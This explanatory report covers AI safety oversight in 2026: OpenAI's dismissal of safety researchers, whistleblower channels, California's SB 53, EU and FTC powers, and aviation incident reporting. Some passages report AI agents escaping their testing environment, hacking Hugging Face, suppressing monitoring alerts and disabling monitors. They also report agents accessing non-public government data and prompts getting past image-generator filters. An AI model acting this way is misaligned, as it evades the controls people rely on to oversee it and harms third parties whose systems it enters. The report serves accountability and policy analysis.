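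On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique made Astra harder to monitor. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security investigators questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

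The researchers described what OpenAI told them at those meetings. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", KJZZ reported. OpenAI's stated reason for Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message by accident. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that she reported the mistake to the executive within minutes.

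OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. On 9 October its research leaders said in a statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

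OpenAI's account is plausible. A company looking for a leak cannot check messages that have disappeared, and it may have found something it cannot publish without harming the people involved. The researchers' account is plausible too. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing his proposal. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and the three say OpenAI was still writing the rules for that investigation while it was under way. OpenAI could also have given them detailed written reasons without publishing anything, and by their account it did not, which counts in their favour. But a company that expects a lawsuit might follow its lawyers' advice to stay vague even if its reasons were good.

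It is also possible that the three broke a rule and that OpenAI would have forgiven this in less troublesome employees. Korbak said people throughout Silicon Valley treat disappearing messages as basic security practice. If colleagues used them with outside contacts and kept their jobs, the claim of pretext would be much stronger. OpenAI has published nothing that would allow that comparison.

### The letter and the replies

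The researchers addressed their letter of 8 October to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They urged OpenAI to bring outside safety auditors into the company as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into the dismissals, so the committees had little to decide in response about the researchers' own case.

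The public replies came from management. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. No reply from the three bodies has become public. The SSC may have looked into the matter privately, but employees who wonder whether it is safe to write to the committee would have no way of knowing whether it did.

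On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the case, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked, among other things, what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and requested answers by 13 November. If OpenAI replied, it does not seem to have published its answers. There is no public sign that the researchers have sued or complained to an agency.

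OpenAI did act on the first recommendation, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-like access. Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something. An employee could therefore tell Apollo about a fault, but Apollo could not publish it on her word alone.

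She might also hesitate to speak. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he has an interest in the dispute. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees cannot see those grounds and could reasonably conclude that speaking up is risky.

### What OpenAI promises to people who raise concerns

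In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI to describe its whistleblower channels "and to whom those channels report", according to the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*. The channels now report mostly to the Compliance team, which manages the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 and that employees can use anonymously. Under the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January, the company divides reports into two kinds and handles them quite differently.

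| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Leaks, improper system access, use of unauthorised communication channels, intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, weak monitoring, insufficient safeguards |
| Who handles it | Usually investigators from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
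| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke the law or a company policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
| Possible result | Discipline, or changes to policies and processes | No further action, or escalation to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC |
| What the reporter can expect | Acknowledgement, normally within two business days, and an update within 30 days | Notice that the review has ended |

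AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among leading AI companies. It is broad enough to cover risks that break no rule. But OpenAI specifies that a review of an AI safety concern is not a formal investigation. If an engineer reports that a safeguard is too weak, Compliance may close the matter after concluding that the appropriate people knew this and accepted the risk. This process is sensible for disagreements between researchers but handles broken promises poorly.

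The requirement of intent is also hard to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI commits to investigating reports of noncompliance. The Raising Concerns Policy treats such noncompliance as an AI safety concern, which gets only a review unless someone broke the rule on purpose. OpenAI may have another procedure for investigating these reports. The requirement is fairly new. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed violations of company AI safety policies as reportable without mentioning intent. The current examples of security and confidentiality misconduct don't mention it either. OpenAI may therefore open a misconduct investigation into an employee who carelessly mishandles restricted data but not into a manager who carelessly leaves a monitor off.

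An OpenAI manager who deliberately switches off a required monitor could face an investigation. The investigator would then report to "the appropriate manager" to agree on any discipline, and might also notify the board's Audit Committee. OpenAI does not specify who the appropriate manager is if the chief executive is under investigation.

The policy supports OpenAI's claim that it had written rules, because it listed improper system access and unauthorised communication channels as misconduct nine months before the three dismissals. But it doesn't explain how those rules apply to someone whose job is to talk to outside investigators. Employees may report to outside authorities, such as regulators, the police and Congress, without telling OpenAI. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood are not among the listed examples, so an employee who goes to them needs OpenAI's authorisation and may later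 have to prove that she had it.

OpenAI has a policy that prohibits retaliation and makes it grounds for dismissal. Anyone who thinks the company has retaliated against them can complain to Compliance, Legal, human resources or Global Security Investigations, the unit that questioned the three researchers. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case. The policy does not provide for an appeal to the board.

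### Two warnings about monitoring, and one about espionage

According to the House Democrats' October letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Congress.

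If the account is right, the two employees had identified the monitoring gap that mattered most in July. OpenAI extended its monitoring to such tests only after the harm. Nothing public shows whether the executives passed the warnings to the SSC or what happened to the two employees afterwards.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, took a security concern to the company's board and said he lost his job as a result. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He warned in a memo that foreign spies, particularly from the Chinese Communist Party, could steal OpenAI's model weights and technical secrets, and he shared the memo with the board after a serious security incident. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner said that human resources called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, and officially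 warned him for sending the memo to the directors.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

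Aschenbrenner's account is uncorroborated but unusually specific. He says a breach of confidentiality was the official reason for his dismissal and his report to the board made the penalty harsher. The directors' response to the memo is not public. Zvi suggests that this episode may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals, because giving Aschenbrenner an explicit reason had made the company look worse. If OpenAI drew that lesson, it would explain later dismissals less fully, whether or not its reasons were good.

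Other employees shared Aschenbrenner's worry. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. In August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve security infrastructure, according to the Reuters story, published in The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

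The danger was real. In October federal agents arrested a former OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. This complicates the story of the three researchers, because security-minded employees had been asking for stricter enforcement of confidentiality, among other things.

### Shane Jones at Microsoft and a lawsuit at xAI

In December 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. The tool ran on OpenAI's model DALL-E 3. He found that it could produce violent and sexualised images and reported this inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's legal department told him to take the post down, and he did.

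Jones still worked for Microsoft when he went public. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress. Microsoft said that month that the techniques he had reported did not get past the safety filters in its own products. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, asking the directors for an independent review. CNBC published his findings on 6 March. Within days Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts involved, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", although CNBC found that other prompts still produced violent images.

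Microsoft partly fixed the problem about three months after the first report, and only after press coverage. It may already have been working on the filters, since it said it was continuously adjusting them. There is no public account of what the board did with his letter.

A former xAI engineer has sued the company, according to press reports from June 2026. The engineer's claims are allegations, which alone cannot establish what xAI did about a report or why it parted with the person who made it. But a lawsuit can bring out evidence that internal channels keep confidential, as Musk's suit against OpenAI did through the testimony of Murati and Kolter. The xAI case could do something similar if it reaches testimony.

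### Whether companies punish leaks more readily than safety breaches

In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argued that OpenAI polices its safety staff strictly but not its own behaviour. They help AI whistleblowers, so they are more likely to meet people with grievances than people whose reports went well. The cases partly support their argument. Korbak, Balesni, Wang and Aschenbrenner all lost their jobs over how they handled information. OpenAI has announced no penalty for anyone who let the ExploitGym evaluation continue in June or who dismissed the earlier warnings about monitoring. Microsoft's lawyers gave Jones a clear order about his post, while his report about the product was passed from one company to the other.

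Some reasons for this difference are innocent. A leak usually has one source, a date and a record on somebody's phone. The failures before the Hugging Face breach were spread over several teams, which makes blame harder to assign. Many safety decisions are also judgement calls that look wrong only in hindsight, and if a company punished them harshly, its staff would soon avoid making any.

Management also has a stronger incentive to punish leaks than to punish poor monitoring, even if the rules on both are equally strict on paper, because a leaked design harms the company that owns it, while a badly monitored model may mainly harm other people.

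The difference is most harmful when telling an outsider about a safety fault breaches confidentiality. The employee who speaks then risks a penalty that the company knows how to impose, while the company may respond to the fault with a software patch and not penalize whoever caused it. An employee who understands this has good reason to stay within internal channels, even when they have already failed her.

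But these cases cannot show how often companies punish people for raising concerns. They are public because something went wrong and someone decided to talk about it. An engineer who reports a missing filter and finds it fixed the next morning has no reason to call a journalist. Discipline for safety breaches is also harder to see than discipline for leaks, because a manager demoted for ignoring an alert is unlikely to publicise the demotion. OpenAI may have penalised people over the Hugging Face breach without announcing it.

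There is also some evidence that OpenAI tolerates considerable criticism. According to Korbak and his colleagues, 394 of its employees signed the petition to pace AI development, and there is no public sign that the company punished more than a few of them for anything. Korbak himself had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad that he was allowed to say so. Public dissent alone evidently did not get people dismissed. Close contact with outside safety groups may have been riskier, but this is hard to judge because hardly any employees had jobs like Korbak's.

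The sample could also undercount people who suffered for making a report, since some may stay silent because they signed a settlement or want to work in the industry again. The companies have much better evidence than outsiders do. OpenAI's Compliance team already tracks every concern it receives, so the company could publish how many reports led to a fix, how many led to discipline, and how many of the people who made them still work there.

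## What California, the European Union and other outside enforcers can do

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, tell the state about the worst incidents and follow their own published safety frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can go further and order a model off the market. But by mid-November 2026 there was no public record of any developer paying a penalty under either law, and California's main lawsuit over a safety incident relies on much older statutes.

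### What SB 53 requires after an incident

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk and responds to serious incidents. A court can penalise the developer if it fails to comply with its own framework.

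A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries that result from theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An incident without harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

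The Hugging Face breach may not meet the definition. Nobody was hurt, and nothing public suggests losses near $1 billion. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, but OpenAI could argue that they exploited software flaws without deceiving anyone. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, but that lapse would almost certainly fall outside the definition because the fault was in a setting, not in a model's behaviour.

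Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a better candidate for a reportable incident. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so deceptively, outside a test, OpenAI may have owed the state a report. The public cannot check whether it filed one, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

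The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send. It may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year. SB 53 gives the office no power to order a repair or stop a model.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can bring such a case. SB 53 does not penalize the incident itself, so a developer whose model caused a disaster would owe nothing under this law if it had followed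 its framework and reported on time. Victims could still sue on other grounds.

### A monthly answer to the reporter and a quarterly one to the directors

The anonymous channel is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that only this group can use the channel, so an engineer in another department who discovers a fault may have to report it another way.

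Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

These improve on OpenAI's voluntary policies. Those policies promise someone who reports an AI safety concern only a notice that the review has ended, and they don't require anyone to tell the board about a substantiated breach. Anthropic's board already gets quarterly updates.

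However, SB 53 requires the company to answer the report without requiring any particular outcome. The company doesn't have to repair the fault by a certain date, and the directors don't have to vote or even reply. As long as its process was "reasonable", a company could meet its obligation by writing to an employee every month for a year that it had looked into her concern and decided to do nothing. The $1 million penalties don't cover the reporting channel either, because the rules on it are in a separate part of the law, on employment. If the company ignored those rules, an employee would probably have to sue.

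Reports under SB 53 may also reach the directors too late to affect a release. The engineer who discovers that a monitor has been off for nine days can report a violation of the law if the company's framework promised that monitor. The directors will eventually read about it, and at OpenAI the report should also reach Zico Kolter, who gets the same regular papers as they do. But if the release is two weeks away, the model may be on sale before she gets her first monthly update, and the directors may not see the report for up to three months, so she would still need to find someone who could delay the release.

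### Protection from retaliation

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report such dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Developers can't use contracts to prevent these reports. LawAI considers the law's major success to be the wider range of safety issues that employees can report to the authorities. Other employees still have California's ordinary whistleblower protections, which cover reports of legal violations.

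The rules on evidence favour the employee. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. The judge cannot suspend the relief during an appeal.

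These rules could partly help the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October. SB 53 probably doesn't protect what they told outside safety groups, because METR and Redwood Research are not on its list of protected recipients. It could protect complaints to their own managers if the three had reasonable cause to think they were describing a catastrophic danger or a violation. Mikita Balesni's conversation with a senior executive about keeping models' reasoning readable might qualify, although proposing a design is quite different from reporting a danger. If a court accepted that such a complaint had contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its reasons in detail, which it has so far avoided doing in public.

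### The European Commission, the FTC and other states

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over information, and it can evaluate the model. It can then ask the provider to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

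These powers are less useful against a model that nobody in Europe can buy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on research models in testing, so a ban on selling those models would not have stopped the test. The Commission could still put pressure on OpenAI through its other products, since a company that sells widely in Europe has reason to answer the Commission's questions.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand documents, sue, and bind a company to an order that lasts for years. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete AI models developed from users' photos, although that case concerned privacy rather than safety. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek a fine if the company later breaks an order.

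New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident once they determine that one has occurred, a fifth of the time California normally allows. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier AI, so a developer may have to report the same incident to several states with different deadlines. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, but not compliance with another state's.

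The table compares what these outside bodies can do with the published powers of the internal ones.

| Body | Compel documents | Order repairs | Halt a model | Fine | Protect reporters | Publish findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require reports from management | Yes | Yes, for releases; unclear for tests | No | No published power | No known duty |
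| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Has access as a senior manager | Yes, as part of management | Shares deployment decisions with the chief executive | No | Company policy bans retaliation | Approves the Risk Reports with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives Risk Reports | No | Only when the company's case rests largely on what competitors would do | No | No published power | Can request an outside review |
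| California Attorney General | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court | Through a court | Through a court, up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Receives reports that SB 53 protects | Court filings; yearly anonymised summary of employee reports from 2027 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives mandatory reports | No | No | No | Keeps reports out of public records | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
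| European Commission | Yes, with fines for refusal | Yes | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | EU whistleblower law | Yes, within confidentiality rules |
| FTC | Yes | Through an order or a court | Through an order or a court | Mostly after a company breaks an order or a specific rule | No protection specific to AI safety | Complaints and orders |

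OpenAI's committee compares well on repairs and halts because it could in principle act within a day, while California would need a judge. No internal body in the table can fine anyone, and only the outside bodies can act over management's objections without relying on the company to carry out their decisions in good faith.

### How large the fines are

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is very small for a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, which would take in that amount in about 13 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $1.2 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations, each deserving the full penalty, to reach the same amount.

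A rational company might therefore accept a $1 million penalty if following its framework would delay a release by even a day. It would be less willing to face the accompanying lawsuit, which can expose internal messages and put executives under oath. For a company about to go public, the lawsuit could easily cost more than the fine.

The penalty in California's current suit against OpenAI could depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the amount sought for each. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public. If the court counted each person misled as a violation, a million people would bring the penalty against one defendant to $2.5 billion.

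### The record by November 2026

The earliest well-known complaint under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as its first with high capability in cyber operations. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models at that level, and that the company had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

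The dispute exposed a weakness in SB 53, which makes companies follow rules they write themselves. If a rule is ambiguous, the company can offer the reading that suits it and clarify the text later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A similar complaint would now probably have to rely on the less demanding Frontier Governance Framework. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public.

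Other authorities have mostly sought information so far. The European Commission has used its new powers to make its first requests for information. The FTC has opened an inquiry into AI developers but has not made any charges public. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records about the July breach, defining the company to include its nonprofit foundation, employees and board members. The subpoena refers to OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the breach as they stood on particular dates in August. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, lawyers do this when they expect a page to change.

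According to California's complaint, as IBTimes UK summarises it, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The systems involved included a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI faced criticism at an Australian hearing for giving notice late. A prompt warning would have helped the people running the portal more than a penalty months later, but SB 53 would not have required one. Developers' reports under SB 53 go to authorities, and it contains no duty to warn an organisation whose systems a model has entered.

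California has gone furthest. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and around the start of October he served an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. This was fairly quick for a state lawsuit, but OpenAI had restarted its largest training run in August, before Bonta announced the investigation. Unless a court grants temporary orders, litigation is too slow to decide whether a particular training run should continue.

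The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance instead of using SB 53's own penalty clause, probably in part because the older laws allow more remedies. Under SB 53, the attorney general can recover only a civil penalty from a developer that breaks its framework. Under the older laws, he can also ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models and to take away profits from the alleged misconduct. Suing under these laws also avoids the question of whether the breach was a critical safety incident. The agreements that OpenAI's nonprofit made with the attorneys general in 2025 set no fine for a breach, and the White House accord that several developers signed in September is voluntary.

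The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the testing environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, but in August OpenAI had written that an internal alert led to the discovery. On either account, OpenAI did not respond adequately to the warnings in May and June.

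California has some financial interest in the success of the AI companies it oversees. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A governor or legislature might hesitate to drive that money away. Bonta still sued OpenAI, which no internal body at the company could have done, but a request to halt its most valuable model would be a harder test of the state's independence.

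Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, naming Sam Altman personally and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight other states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Associated Press reported. Florida's suit concerns a product rather than a laboratory failure, but it shows that an outside enforcer can pursue a chief executive without the support of his employees or investors. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 turned out to need that support.

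### What outside enforcers cannot see for themselves

Outside bodies have stronger powers than internal ones, but they depend on what people inside the companies notice and report. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Not all of these cases were cyberattacks, but the state would not have known the number without OpenAI's own count.

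A subpoena gives the state a right to documents, but the company still does the searching. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. In the complaint, California describes OpenAI's response as publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, a court can order fuller answers, but officials still need to know enough about a company's monitoring systems to ask for the right records, and Kolter's committee faces a similar difficulty even with far better access.

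SB 53 may reward poor monitoring. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that misses an incident can go months without owing a report. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January 2026 and came to light in August. Even if it had met the definition of a critical safety incident, the deadline would have fallen in late August or early September. A company that reads its logs every day will find more incidents and have more to report than a careless competitor.

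Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports a partial remedy proposed by OpenAI. The company wants the state to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, such as conduct that could break through another organisation's security. This would cover the gap that let OpenAI's own agents reach Hugging Face unnoticed. OpenAI had already adopted similar monitoring when it made the proposal, so the amendment would require little change from OpenAI while obliging competitors to do the same. It would still be a good rule, especially if the state could check that the monitoring was running.

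California asked anyone with relevant information to contact the attorney general, both when it announced the subpoena and when it sued. NPR reported that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If OpenAI did so, it made employees, the attorney general's best source, less likely to come forward and weakened its own internal channels.

Outside enforcers can make employees more reluctant to report safety concerns. Alabama has demanded the names of everyone at OpenAI who raised one, according to The Next Web. Investigators have good reason to want the names, since these people could testify about who knew of the monitoring gap and when. But an employee who told a manager in confidence that the tests were unsafe may not have agreed to become a witness, and her employer would have to compile the list.

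## Reporting systems that cannot punish: aviation, hospitals and company hotlines

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator arranged this because it expected to hear about more hazards if pilots didn't have to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that several writers on AI governance have proposed copying the model. If reporting makes flying safer without enforcement, the internal bodies at AI companies may not need enforcement either, though "without enforcement" can mean two different things.

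### Two meanings of "without enforcement"

Suppose a mechanic fits the wrong valve because two parts have nearly identical labels, and she reports it. Saying that the reporting system lacks enforcement could mean that it doesn't punish her for the mistake, or that whoever receives her report can't make anyone change the labels.

A reporting system may protect the person who reports a mistake, have the power to correct its cause, do both, or do neither. If a mechanic reports a mistake caused by unclear labels, a regulator could forgive her and order the manufacturer to relabel the parts. A company hotline could leave her open to dismissal and have no power over the labels, so she would risk her job by reporting and the next mechanic may still make the same mistake.

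A regulator can also forgive the person who reports a problem and still punish others involved. If a supervisor told the mechanic to fit whatever part was on the shelf, the regulator can waive the mechanic's penalty and fine the supervisor. This matters for AI companies because an engineer who reports a switched-off monitor is usually reporting someone else's decision.

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries and found a tension between learning from incidents and holding people accountable for them. Few systems do both. If a regulator asks people to volunteer their errors and then fines them, people will soon stop reporting errors. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need a separate system for each.

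### How NASA handles a report

The programme followed the 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia because its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Washington's Dulles airport. Investigators found that people in aviation were not sharing what they knew, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the warning on to TWA.

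The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in April 1975. That August, it handed the processing of reports to NASA, which neither writes aviation rules nor punishes people who break them. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes the FAA as the agency that polices aviation, with the power to do both. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure.

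Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics or anyone else can send NASA a report on paper or online. NASA first screens it for crimes and accidents. It refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. NASA also sends both kinds to the FAA, and it leaves the reporters' names on them.

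NASA removes the names from all other reports. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions, then they stamp it with the time and return it without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly alerts the FAA after removing the names. It publishes its findings periodically for everyone else in aviation.

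The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports, and its own regulations bar it from using them to penalise anyone, again except for crimes and accidents. It may still hear of a violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. The pilot can then produce the returned strip. The FAA may still find that he broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

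- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that he is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years.
- He sent NASA his report within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this waiver. They want it because the FAA can suspend their licences, so the leniency that brings in reports depends on the agency's power to punish.

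Repairs depend on the FAA too. NASA can warn that a runway sign is confusing but cannot order the airport to replace it. The FAA can require airlines to fix a fault and can ground their aircraft if they don't. It doesn't have to act on every warning from NASA, but an airline that ignores a known hazard has to consider that the FAA may have heard about it.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system had received more than two million reports by 2023. Wei and Heim write that experts often treat it as the gold standard for voluntary reporting, and that it has brought out information unavailable elsewhere. This is good evidence that people learn from the system, but it doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented. That effect would be very hard to separate from the effects of better aircraft, better training and the FAA's ordinary enforcement.

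### A committee of airline, union and regulator

Wei and Heim point out in a longer version of their paper that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One of them, the Aviation Safety Action Program, trades the anonymity that NASA provides for a better chance of a specific repair.

An airline joins the programme by signing an agreement with the FAA and usually a union. When an employee submits a report, a committee with one representative from each party reviews it. The members must agree on whether to accept the report and what should follow. They might send a pilot for extra training or recommend that the airline rewrite a checklist. If they accept the report, the pilot avoids the usual penalties but can lose this protection by not completing the training. The programme excludes deliberate disregard for safety, crimes, and cases involving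 drugs or alcohol.

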